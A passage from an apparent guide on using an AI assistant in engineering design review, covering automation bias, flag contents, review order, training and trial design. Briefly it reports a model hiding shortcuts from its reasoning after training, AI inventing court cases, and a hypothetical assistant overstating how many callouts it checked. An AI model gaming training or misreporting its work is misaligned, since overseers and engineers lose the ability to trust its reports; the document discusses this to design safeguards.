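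Spending less time on each flag could free engineers to search the unflagged items. At $100 an hour, the $25 check assumed so far takes 15 minutes, so checking all 80 flags in the worked package takes 20 hours. If better flags cut each check to five minutes, checking all 80 would take less than seven hours. The 13 hours saved would cover most of the 15 hours needed to search the unflagged items.

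But engineers may not spend the time that way. When 98% of the containers without an alarm were good, the students checked almost none of them. When 93% were good, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% when they had the additional task. The worked package's unflagged items are sound even more often than that, so on this evidence few engineers would check them, however easy it was.

Stating how serious a flagged problem is may encourage people to check it. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students look for a digit in a blurry image with help from an automatic system. Students lost 2 points for taking a second look and earned 10 for a right answer. Those whose system was prone to false alarms took a second look more often when the researchers described the task as cancer screening than when they described it as sorting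 tissue. The description made no clear difference with the other two systems. The two versions of the task also used different colours and labels, so the perceived risk may not be the only cause.

### The contents of a flag

Suppose a company standard limits the tolerance on holes for locating pins, which hold two parts in position. A drawing gives one such hole a wider tolerance than the standard allows. The manufacturer may have an approved exception, but the assistant cannot open the register of exceptions. The flag could read as follows, with invented drawing and clause numbers:

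| Part of the flag | Example |
|---|---|
| Location | Drawing B-210, revision C, sheet 2, zone C4 (hole outlined on the drawing) |
| Requirement | Company standard 14, 2025 edition, clause 4.2: "Holes for locating pins: total tolerance 0.015 mm or less" |
| Value read | Diameter 8.00 mm, +0.030 / 0 |
| Comparison | The total tolerance is 0.030 mm, twice the limit |
| Not checked | Register of approved exceptions (no access); drawing of the matching pin |
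| What would overturn it | An approved exception that covers this hole at revision C, or evidence that the hole does not locate a pin |

The likelihood and the severity go above these lines, as they did for the smudged dimension.

The engineer can rule out a reading error in a few seconds by comparing the value with the outlined hole. The engineer then searches the register. If it contains an exception for revision C, the engineer dismisses the flag and records the exception's number. If it contains only an exception for revision B, somebody has to decide whether that exception still applies. If there is no exception, the engineer can tighten the tolerance or request an exception.

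A shorter flag might read "Violates clause 4.2. Change the tolerance to 0.015 mm." An engineer who checks only the clause would confirm the violation and might make the change. If there is an exception, making the change would be a commission error, and the manufacturer would have to make a more precise hole than the product needs. The last two lines of the longer flag are meant to prevent this.

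Keeping the value separate from the comparison also helps an engineer see where a mistake is. If the assistant misread 0.010 as 0.030, the second line from the drawing is wrong but the arithmetic is right. If the hole is only for a cable, the assistant read the value correctly but the clause doesn't apply.

Some flags need different contents. For an ambiguous note, the comparison could give the two ways a builder might read it, and the assistant could use the last line to ask for a document that rules one of them out. A missing dimension has no value to quote, so the flag should list the views the assistant searched.

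No experiment seems to have tested this set of contents on design reviewers. The maze and fact-checking studies support putting the evidence where the engineer can see it, and the trivia study below supports pointing to specific evidence. Only reasoning supports including the lines on what the assistant did not check and what would overturn the flag. Every part of the flag should be short, because reading the flag takes up part of the time needed to check it. Longer reasoning can go behind a click. A team can also arrange the review so that engineers judge the item before they see the explanation.

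### Citations that do not support the claim

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who teamed up with AI agents. Each team answered a question, saw the AI's answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question. But players also trusted explanations because they contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, while coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. The explanations were not randomly assigned, so the agents that cited clues may have been better in other ways too.

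Citing "clause 4.2" can make an engineer trust a flag more, even if the clause is about something else. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even though they gave weak support, and audits that found AI search tools citing sources that did not reliably support their claims. It also mentions *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI had invented.

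An AI can also appeal to a source without identifying it. Biswas and Lin examined almost 370,000 chatbot answers to which the user had replied about a claim or recommendation. About 32% contained wording that appealed to research, experts or another authority, and 1.3% contained a written-out web address. The true gap is probably smaller, because the software detected such wording by matching phrases and some records had lost the links that users originally saw. Still, a model can easily write "industry standards require" without naming a standard that an engineer could check.

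Software can catch some bad citations before the engineer sees the flag. It can search the standard for the quoted sentence and, if the sentence isn't there, withhold the flag or mark the citation as unconfirmed. It can also check that the edition is the one the contract requires. Neither test shows that the clause applies to the hole. The team has to check that by opening the cited clauses for a sample of flags and counting how many support the claim. It should keep this count separate from the PPV, because a flag can point to a real defect and cite the wrong clause. An engineer who looks up that clause may then dismiss the defect.

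### Reasons that do not match how the assistant worked

An explanation can also be correct about the drawing but wrong about how the assistant reached its conclusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people) from faithfulness (whether it reflects the process that produced the answer). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

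Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have concluded that it had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

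For the hole tolerance, an unfaithful explanation does limited harm. The engineer can see the hole, the clause and the two numbers, and the violation is real even if the assistant found it in some other way. The harm is greater when the engineer can't verify the result as easily. Suppose the assistant reports that it compared all 30 callouts on a sheet with their details, but it compared only 10 and assumed the rest were similar. Nothing on the drawing would reveal this, and an engineer who relied on the report would skip 20 unchecked callouts.

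The software should therefore fill in the "not checked" line and the coverage statement from its own log of which files it opened and which comparisons it ran, not from the model's account of its work. The log can show that the model never opened a page, but not how well it examined a page it did open. Developers who train an assistant should also not penalise it for writing "I did not open sheet 12". Any penalty should depend on whether the log shows that it opened the sheet.

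A team can test whether the assistant's stated reasons affect its flags by changing part of the input and seeing whether the output changes, a method researchers use on text. In a copy of the drawing, the team changes the hole's tolerance from 0.030 mm to 0.015 mm and runs the review again. If the assistant still flags the hole for the same reason, either it misread the new value or the tolerance did not produce the flag. Repeating this on 50 flags would take an engineer a day or two and would show which classes of defect the assistant gives trustworthy reasons for.

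## Arranging the review and preparing the engineers

An engineer who reads the assistant's 80 flags before opening the drawings will probably search the drawings differently from one who reads the flags afterwards. A team can arrange the work in four ways:

- The assistant reviews the package first, and the engineer starts from its flags.
- The engineer reviews the package first, then looks at the flags.
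- The engineer and the assistant review it separately, and somebody merges the two lists.
- The engineer does the whole review, and the assistant only does clerical work such as formatting and filling in templates.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) compares these arrangements mathematically for safety analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could hurt people. The comparison is purely theoretical, using plausible, illustrative numbers rather than measurements. The model is still useful because it shows what would have to be true for each arrangement to work.

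### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI's output narrows what an engineer thinks to look for. In Siddique's model, four mechanisms each leave the engineer with only a fraction of the normal ability to find what the AI missed.

| Mechanism | Effect on the engineer | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Looks for the kinds of problem the AI listed, and finds it harder to think of others | 0.8 |
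| Attention allocation | Spends effort on checking the AI's findings instead of searching | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Drops some findings because the AI did not report them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Has less time, because managers saw the AI finish in minutes | 0.6 |

The 0.3 is based on the assumption that engineers spend 70% of their effort checking the AI's output. Siddique puts this share at 60 to 70%, but that is the author's own estimate.

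The fractions multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so the engineer finds what the AI missed at only a tenth of the usual rate. In Siddique's example, an engineer alone finds 85% of the problems and the AI finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the two together find

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68,

or 68%, which is 17 points lower than the engineer alone. The next table gives the formula for each arrangement, with h for the share an engineer finds alone, a for the share the AI finds and m for the 0.10. The last column applies the same formulas to the worked package, where the engineer finds 60% of the defects and the assistant 80%.

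| Arrangement | Share found | Siddique's example | Worked package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | h | 85% | 60% |
| Assistant first | a + (1 − a)mh | 68% | 81% |
| Engineer first | h + (1 − h)p(1 − q)a | 90% | 76% |
| Separate, then merged | 1 − cb − (1 − c)(1 − h)^k(1 − a) | 88% | 82% |
| Assistant does clerical work only | h(1 − ed) | 84% | 59% |

When the engineer goes first, p is the share of the AI's additional findings that the engineer accepts (70%), and q is how much seeing the engineer's list weakens the AI's search (30%). For separate reviews, k is the number of engineers, c is how strongly their blind spots and the AI's overlap (0.3), and b is the chance that such a shared blind spot hides a problem (0.4). For clerical work, e is the chance that a task classed as clerical needs judgement (3%), and d is the share of problems this affects (50%).

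The comparison in Siddique's example is not quite fair. The 88% for separate reviews comes from three engineers, while the other arrangements use one. With one engineer, the formula gives 84%, which is less than the same engineer finds alone. That is impossible if the merged list keeps everything the engineer found. The example also applies time compression only to the assistant-first arrangement. If managers cut the engineer's time by the same 40% in the engineer-first arrangement, its result falls from 90% to 67%, and its advantage disappears.

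The model also gives the lowest AI performance at which going first does no harm:

a ≥ h(1 − m) / (1 − mh).

In Siddique's example, this is 84% (the paper prints 74%, which does not follow from its formula). In the worked package, it is 57%. The assistant finds 80%, so even an engineer strongly affected by the competence shadow does better with the assistant than without it.

In the worked package, assistant first even finds more than engineer first, 81% compared with 76%. This is mainly because engineers in the model accept every correct flag when the assistant goes first, but only 70% of its additional findings when it goes second. If they accepted them all, and the assistant had not seen their notes, engineer first would find 92%. So a team that lets engineers go first also has to make sure that they consider the flags seriously afterwards. The model leaves out false flags, which are a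 good reason for engineers not to accept everything.

### What experiments on the order of work found

The closest experiment on whether the person or the AI should answer first comes from medicine. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) reports a trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% if the AI went first. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first, a statistically significant difference.

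These results don't support a large competence shadow. However, the AI scored 87% by itself, so following it usually led to the right answer, and each case had a short list of possible answers. A drawing package has hundreds of places to check, so an engineer can miss much more.

The trial also found that the doctors influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI sometimes followed the doctor's answer despite instructions to disregard it. Newer models may do this less, but design software can avoid the problem by running the assistant before the engineer writes anything and hiding the flags until the engineer has finished.

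Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept advice. Communications of the ACM reports on a Harvard experiment by Buçinca that tested it. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The results for 199 people were as follows.

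| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer choosing first over a simple delay.

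Committing to an answer first is, by itself, weak protection against the AI's errors. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about meals for people with diabetes. For each question, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI was wrong, participants abandoned 94 of their 203 right answers. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%.

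Participants then answered a third time with one of six kinds of support, such as a written explanation, the AI's confidence level or questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect. The paper's abstract and results section conflict on whether some of these improved accuracy, and confidence levels are the only kind for which both report an improvement. The reflective questions took the most effort to process and brought no significant gain. With 18 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

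An engineer who has written "wall width checked, correct" could cross it out as soon as the assistant flags the width as wrong. The review software can keep the engineer's first judgement on record and prompt for evidence for any change, such as a dimension in the original file. When neither the engineer nor the assistant has clear evidence, a second engineer should decide. This procedure is more specific than a general prompt to reflect, though nobody seems to have tested it on drawings.

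### What reviewers like and have time for

Reviewers often prefer to see the AI's findings first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) studied ten developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. Each reviewed two real code changes, one with an AI review shown at the start and one with an AI that only answered questions. Most preferred having the review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Developers who knew the code well or wanted full control were more inclined to ask the AI questions when they needed to.

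The researchers interviewed the developers but did not count the defects the developers found, so the study is evidence of what reviewers like, not of what helps them find defects. One developer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's list and missing something that wasn't on it. As a compromise, the same developer suggested that the AI summarise the change and the reviewer look for problems before asking the AI whether there are any more. In design review, a summary of the changes since the last revision could give engineers the orientation they want without telling them where the defects are.

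People can dislike the features that protect their judgement. In the Harvard experiment, people who liked or trusted a version of the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. According to Communications of the ACM, participants disliked the forcing, and those who benefited most already tended to reason things through. The article also quotes a researcher who expects professionals in high-stakes work to tolerate it better than consumers, who usually abandon demanding systems.

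Lack of time is a better objection to engineer-first review than dislike, but engineer-first review need not take longer. Suppose that searching an item takes one minute and checking a flag takes five. If the assistant goes first, the engineer needs 22 hours to judge 80 flags and search the other 920 items. If the engineer goes first, they spend 16.7 hours searching all 1,000 items and find about 19 of the flagged defects. Checking the other 61 flags takes another five hours, which brings the total to about 22 hours. Putting the assistant first saves time only if the engineer skips the search, which cuts the work to less than seven hours but leaves eight defects in the design.

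A team that can't spare 22 hours for the full search can divide the package by what the assistant is good at. In the worked package, it finds 28 of the 30 text defects but only 4 of the 10 linework defects. Engineers could search the linework before seeing any flags on it, and only judge the flags on the text items. This would take about 15 hours and find 35.6 defects on average, compared with 36.8 for the full search. At $100 an hour, it saves about $700, but the extra 1.2 missed defects cost $2,400, so it makes sense only when a deadline rules out the full search. Before seeing the flags, engineers should also judge whether the design meets the owner's needs, since the assistant doesn't check that.

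Whichever order a team chooses, it should set the number of hours for the engineer's own search before the assistant runs. Siddique describes a pattern in which managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast, see no harm in the output, and shorten it again. Missed defects may not surface for months, so the managers would have no warning to stop.

### Letting engineers see the assistant fail

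Engineers who have only seen the assistant succeed have little reason to keep searching. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures during training changes this. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it handled all ten faults correctly for half the students and missed two for the other half.

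When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only received the warning overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%, apparently because the warned group had learned the same lesson from the first miss. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and having experienced misses made no difference.

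An earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. Seeing one kind of failure seems to make people wary only of that kind. Engineers therefore need to experience both false flags and misses in training, especially misses, which they seldom notice in ordinary work.

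A larger study found that experience of wrong advice can also reduce commission errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a similar aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end. Of the students who had not seen the aid fail before, 20% followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had seen it fail once at the start of the session. That early failure sharply reduced trust, which was still lower than the other students' after 15 correct diagnoses. A training session should therefore also include plenty of correct flags, or engineers may trust the assistant too little.

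Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the data that contradicted it. Most of the five seem not to have taken in what they saw. So a design team can't infer from a log of opened sheets that the engineer checked them. Asking the engineer to write down the value read from the drawing would give better evidence.

Some trained students still made both kinds of error, which is compatible with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias. The simulations lasted only a few hours, so they don't show whether the effect persists over months of routine work.

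General teaching about AI is not enough to protect people from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who could consult sound advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but the errors still had a large effect on doctors who had taken it.

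For design review, a practice session could use an old package whose defects the team knows. The assistant's output would include correct flags, a few false ones with convincing explanations, and some misses of the kinds found in testing, such as linework defects. Engineers should learn the answer after each sheet, while they still remember what they looked at and why. The session is worth repeating when the vendor changes the model or the firm takes on a new kind of project, because the assistant's typical failures may change.

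### Seeded defects in live reviews

A team can continue this practice in real work by planting a few known defects that the assistant doesn't flag. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Engineers who find a planted defect learn that unflagged items are worth searching, and those who miss one find out the same day rather than during construction.

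The most serious drawback of seeding defects is that somebody might build one. The team should plant defects only in a review copy, keep a register of them, and check the released drawings against the originals before anyone seals the released set. Someone other than the signing engineer must hold the register and give it to that engineer before the design is certified. For a safety-critical package, a separate practice package is better, because a live test isn't worth even a small chance of releasing a false dimension.

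If the team plants the defects before the assistant runs, the assistant may flag them, and they then no longer test the engineer's own search. If the team plants them afterwards, the coverage statement may list an altered item as checked. Engineers need to know in advance that this can happen, or they may blame the assistant for missing a defect that was added after it ran.

Seeding defects also gives engineers more reason to search the unflagged items, because adding five to the eight real misses raises the share that are defective from 0.9% to 1.4%. But engineers may learn to recognize how the team plants defects instead of learning to spot real errors, and every planted defect takes time to create, find and remove.

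The results are a poor measure of any one engineer. An engineer who finds three of five seeded defects could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Managers who used such a score in a performance review would mostly be judging luck, and engineers would have good reason to resent the exercise. A team should agree to the seeding beforehand and use individual results only as feedback to the engineer concerned.

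### Who answers for the review

The signing engineer remains responsible under each of these arrangements, and the professional guidance described earlier does not prescribe any one of them. But under the North Carolina board's rule, engineers must be able to reproduce an AI's output without AI. An engineer can reproduce a flag by adding up the same dimensions, but reproducing "no defect found" for 870 items would mean reviewing all 870. An engineer who only judges the flags should therefore not certify that the whole package has had an independent check.

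The finished review doesn't show how much independent work went into it. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even though an engineer thought one through and only edited the AI's draft of the other. Siddique suggests that safety assessors ask which arrangement the team used for each task, whether the AI was good enough to go first, and which findings came from the AI. A design team can answer these questions if its software records when the engineer finished searching, when the flags appeared, and what changed afterwards.

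### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. The students in the spacecraft experiments knew that their aid could fail, and many still followed it, so an on-screen warning would be a poor way to serve the article's purpose.

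As of early December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply to any system. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

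Most design review assistants will probably remain outside Article 14 even after those dates. FEDIL's examples of the Annex III fields include employment screening, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and its examples of regulated products include medical devices and machinery. An assistant that checks the drawings of a medical device is not part of the device. The critical infrastructure category covers safety components used to manage and operate it, so the category does not naturally include software that reviews the plans for a substation.

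An assistant could still fall into the high-risk category if its vendor sold it as a way to score engineers, because Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. The category's boundaries are not fully settled, and the law firm Paul Weiss reported in July 2026 that the European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still in draft. A vendor selling in the EU should check its product's intended use against the final guidelines. An engineering firm should not assume that an assistant on the market has passed any legal test for automation bias.

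## Testing engineers and assistant together

A test set can show that an assistant finds 80% of defects, but not what engineers will do with its flags. To study this in software, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, injected 48 problems, from misleading documentation to logic errors, into 12 small programs. Then 29 developers did 72 reviews of the programs. They worked alone in 24 reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another 24. In the remaining 24, they started from a review that the researchers had written themselves but presented as automatic, and that named every injected problem.

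Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the injected problems. Developers who started from GPT-4 reviews also found a median of 50%, although those reviews contained 42% of the problems on average. If they had searched as well as the developers working alone and kept everything the tool found, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58), assuming the problems the tool found were no easier for developers to find than the others. But they looked mainly at the lines the tool had commented on. They kept 89% of the problems it reported and saved no time. Even a review that listed every injected problem saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment.

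Current models would find far more than 42%. But neither the tool's detection rate nor the 89% figure would have shown that the developers had largely stopped searching on their own.

### A trial before release

A design team can run a similar trial with drawings. Each engineer reviews one package without the assistant, one with the assistant's current display, and one with a changed display, such as one that adds a coverage statement. The two displays should differ in only one respect, or the team won't know which change caused a difference in the results.

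Each package could be half the size of the worked package, with 500 items and 20 defects. The assistant flags 16 of the defects, misses 4 and also flags 24 sound items. The team should save this output beforehand so that every engineer sees the same flags.

The four misses should be defects that the assistant missed in testing, which in this example are mostly in the linework. Hiding four of its correct flags would be easier but would mostly test whether engineers can find defects in the text. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers of chip design code, recommends real defects where possible, because artificial faults concealed some of the reviewers' misses.

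In radiology trials, every reader typically judges every case under each condition, according to *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*. But an engineer who has found a wrong dimension will probably remember it, so this trial needs three different packages of similar size and difficulty. No two packages match perfectly, so each one should appear in every condition, with different engineers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used this method for code, showing some participants a segment labelled as AI-generated and others the same segment without the label.

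The order in which engineers work with and without the assistant also matters, because they may improve with practice. In the sonar experiment by Knocton and colleagues, people working without automation were right 70% of the time in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, compared with 81–82% with automation. If only the first block had been used for comparison, the automation would have appeared to cause an improvement that probably came from practice. Engineers should therefore complete a practice package before the trial, and the order should vary between groups.

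| Group | First package | Second package | Third package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, alone | B, present display | C, changed display |
| 2 | C, present display | A, changed display | B, alone |
| 3 | B, changed display | C, alone | A, present display |

Three more groups work through the same sequences in reverse, so that no condition always follows the same one.

### What to measure

The trial needs five measures:

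- **Joint misses:** the defects that remain after the review, counted separately for those the assistant flagged and those it missed.
- **Wrong flags accepted:** the share of false flags that lead the engineer to report or change a sound item.
- **Right judgements overturned:** how often an engineer who first judged an item correctly switches to the assistant's wrong answer. Engineers have to record a judgement before they see the flag, and only items on which the assistant is wrong count.
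- **Time:** the hours spent on judging flags and on searching unflagged items, recorded separately.
- **Joint d′:** the sensitivity index, calculated from the engineer's final list of defects.

The team should also inspect the corrected drawings, because an engineer can accept a real flag and then fix the defect wrongly. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) takes a similar approach to software, judging an AI review by whether the final program is more correct than the draft and counting repairs and newly introduced errors separately.

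Suppose that the trial gives the following averages per package.

| | Alone | Present display | Changed display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found, of the 16 defects the assistant flags | 9.6 | 14 | 14 |
| Found, of the 4 defects it misses | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Joint misses, of 20 defects | 8 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| False flags accepted, of 24 | n/a | 6 | 6 |
| All sound items reported as defective, of 480 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
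| d′ | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The assistant clearly helps, but engineers who use the present display find only 20% of the defects the assistant misses, compared with 60% when they work alone. The changed display raises that 20% to 40%. The joint d′ rises by only 0.1 because the assistant leaves just 4 of the 20 defects unflagged, so a team that looked only at d′ might discard a useful change.

### The ceiling on joint performance

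To judge whether a joint d′ of 2.7 is good, the team needs to know the best that these engineers could achieve with this assistant. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an approximation for a person using a binary aid, which either flags an item or doesn't:

best joint d′ = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A),

where d′H is the person's sensitivity alone and d′A is the aid's. If the two could share all their evidence, the best joint d′ would be √(d′H² + d′A²). A bare flag doesn't show how strong the aid's evidence is, and the last term accounts for this loss. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best achievable result for many pairs of values and found that 0.3 fitted them well.

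In the trial, the engineers' d′ is 2.3 and the assistant's is 2.5, so the ceiling is

√(2.3² + 2.5² − 0.3 × 2.3 × 2.5) = 3.1.

With the present display, the engineers are about 14% below the ceiling, which is a typical shortfall. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students sort simulated factory items with the help of an automatic classifier, and the joint d′ of student and classifier was 10–15% below the ceiling. Students with a d′ of 1 who used a classifier with a d′ of 2.3 reached only 2.0, so they would have done better by always following the classifier.

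The joint d′ moves towards the person's own d′ when they trust an aid too little, and towards the aid's when they trust it too much. Which error does more harm therefore depends on whether the person or the aid is better at the task. On the linework, the assistant's d′ is only 1.2. If the engineers' d′ there is also 2.3, the best they can reach together is 2.4, and engineers who trust the linework flags too much could easily do worse than they would alone. The team should calculate the ceiling separately for each class of defect. If one d′ is less than 0.3 times the other, the team should use the larger d′ as the ceiling, because the formula gives a value below it.

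The formula assumes that the person and the aid have independent information. If the engineers and the assistant have trouble reading the same smudged digits, the true ceiling is lower. The formula also assumes that a flag doesn't change the evidence the person sees. But a flag that outlines the hole and quotes the clause does change it, so engineers could score above this ceiling. That would suggest that the contents of the flags were helping them judge.

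People often fall further short of the best possible performance when they have a better aid. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people and found the largest gap when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's results with seven models of how they might use an aid that was right 93% of the time. The results best matched a model in which people who disagree with the aid side with it 93% of the time, regardless of the evidence in the case. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the general shortfall in a search task, which is closer to checking drawings. A vendor that improves an assistant should repeat the trial, because engineers may use only part of the improvement.

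### How many engineers the trial needs

The most important comparison is the share of unflagged defects that engineers find with each display. To detect a rise from 20% to 40%, the trial needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.2)² = 78,

or about 80 observations per condition. Each observation is one engineer's chance to find one unflagged defect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. A rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 observations.

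Each engineer supplies several observations, and these are not independent, because a careful engineer will tend to find most of the defects and a hurried one few. The team has to multiply the 80 by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of observations per engineer in each condition and ρ measures how alike they are. The protocol for a breast-screening trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, uses this formula for batches of 40 women. Its ρ was so small that the sample grew by only 9%, but engineers' thoroughness probably varies much more. With four unflagged defects per package and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.3. The trial then needs 104 observations per condition, or 26 engineers, and 30 would fill the six groups evenly.

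With ten unflagged defects in each package, the test would need only 16 engineers. But the engineers might notice that the assistant was missing far more defects than usual and search harder than they would at work.

Radiology studies can use smaller samples because the same reader judges each case with and without the tool. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis Improves the Detection of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer on Multiparametric-MRI* calculated that 134 readings of cancer cases would be enough to detect a difference between 81% and 88%. Without this pairing, it would have needed more than 400 readings per condition. Using different packages in each condition loses most of this advantage, but comparing each engineer's own results across conditions recovers some of it, so 26 engineers may be a cautious estimate.

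At one minute per item and five per flag, 30 engineers would need about 910 hours, which would cost $91,000. In the worked package, finding 40% of the eight misses instead of 20% saves $3,200, before counting any extra search time. The trial would pay for itself after about 28 such packages, so it suits a vendor or a group of firms better than one small firm. A firm with six engineers could reliably detect only a very large rise in the share of misses found, from 20% to about 60%, but it could still learn that its engineers had almost stopped searching.

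### Why agreement and confidence are poor substitutes

Asking engineers how they feel about the assistant, or counting how often they agree with it, would take much less work than testing them together, but an agreement rate doesn't show whether engineers accept the right flags. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers have often used agreement to measure appropriate reliance. If one engineer accepts 32 of the worked package's 80 flags, all of them real, and another accepts 32 at random, about 13 real and 19 false, both agree with the assistant 40% of the time.

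Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Tufano's team asked developers how confident they were in each finished review. Developers found half of the injected problems when working alone and usually all of them when starting from the complete review, but their confidence ratings were about the same in both cases.

Benk and Sokol also point out that judging whether people trust an AI appropriately requires knowing which of its outputs are correct, and that many real decisions have no correct answer. The trial can therefore measure how well engineers catch a wrong dimension, but not how well they judge whether a building will suit its owner.

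### What developers do with AI comments

Once engineers use the assistant on live projects, the team no longer has a list of correct answers to check it against, and the easiest data to collect are the engineers' responses to flags. Software teams already have a lot of this data. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 pairs, each made up of a comment by the AI code reviewer CodeRabbit and a developer's reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. They rejected comments for the following reasons:

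| Reason | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| The reported problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the scope of the change | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

The rejection rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool was wrong. Developers rejected 56% of the comments in the study, but only 24% of all comments described problems that did not exist. A design team should record the reason for each dismissal. Otherwise, it may try to improve how the assistant reads drawings when it should instead give the assistant access to the register of approved exceptions.

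The percentages also cover only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the 332,693 that CodeRabbit posted in these projects. Developers may be more likely to reply when they disagree, and may fix a real problem without replying.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether software could predict which comments developers would reject, so that it could hide them. The best of their models, a small one trained on past replies, identified 87% of the comments that developers rejected, and 68% of its predicted rejections were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 76%, compared with about 70% for predicting that developers would reject every comment. At the study's rejection rate, the filter would also hide roughly half of the comments that developers accepted or discussed.

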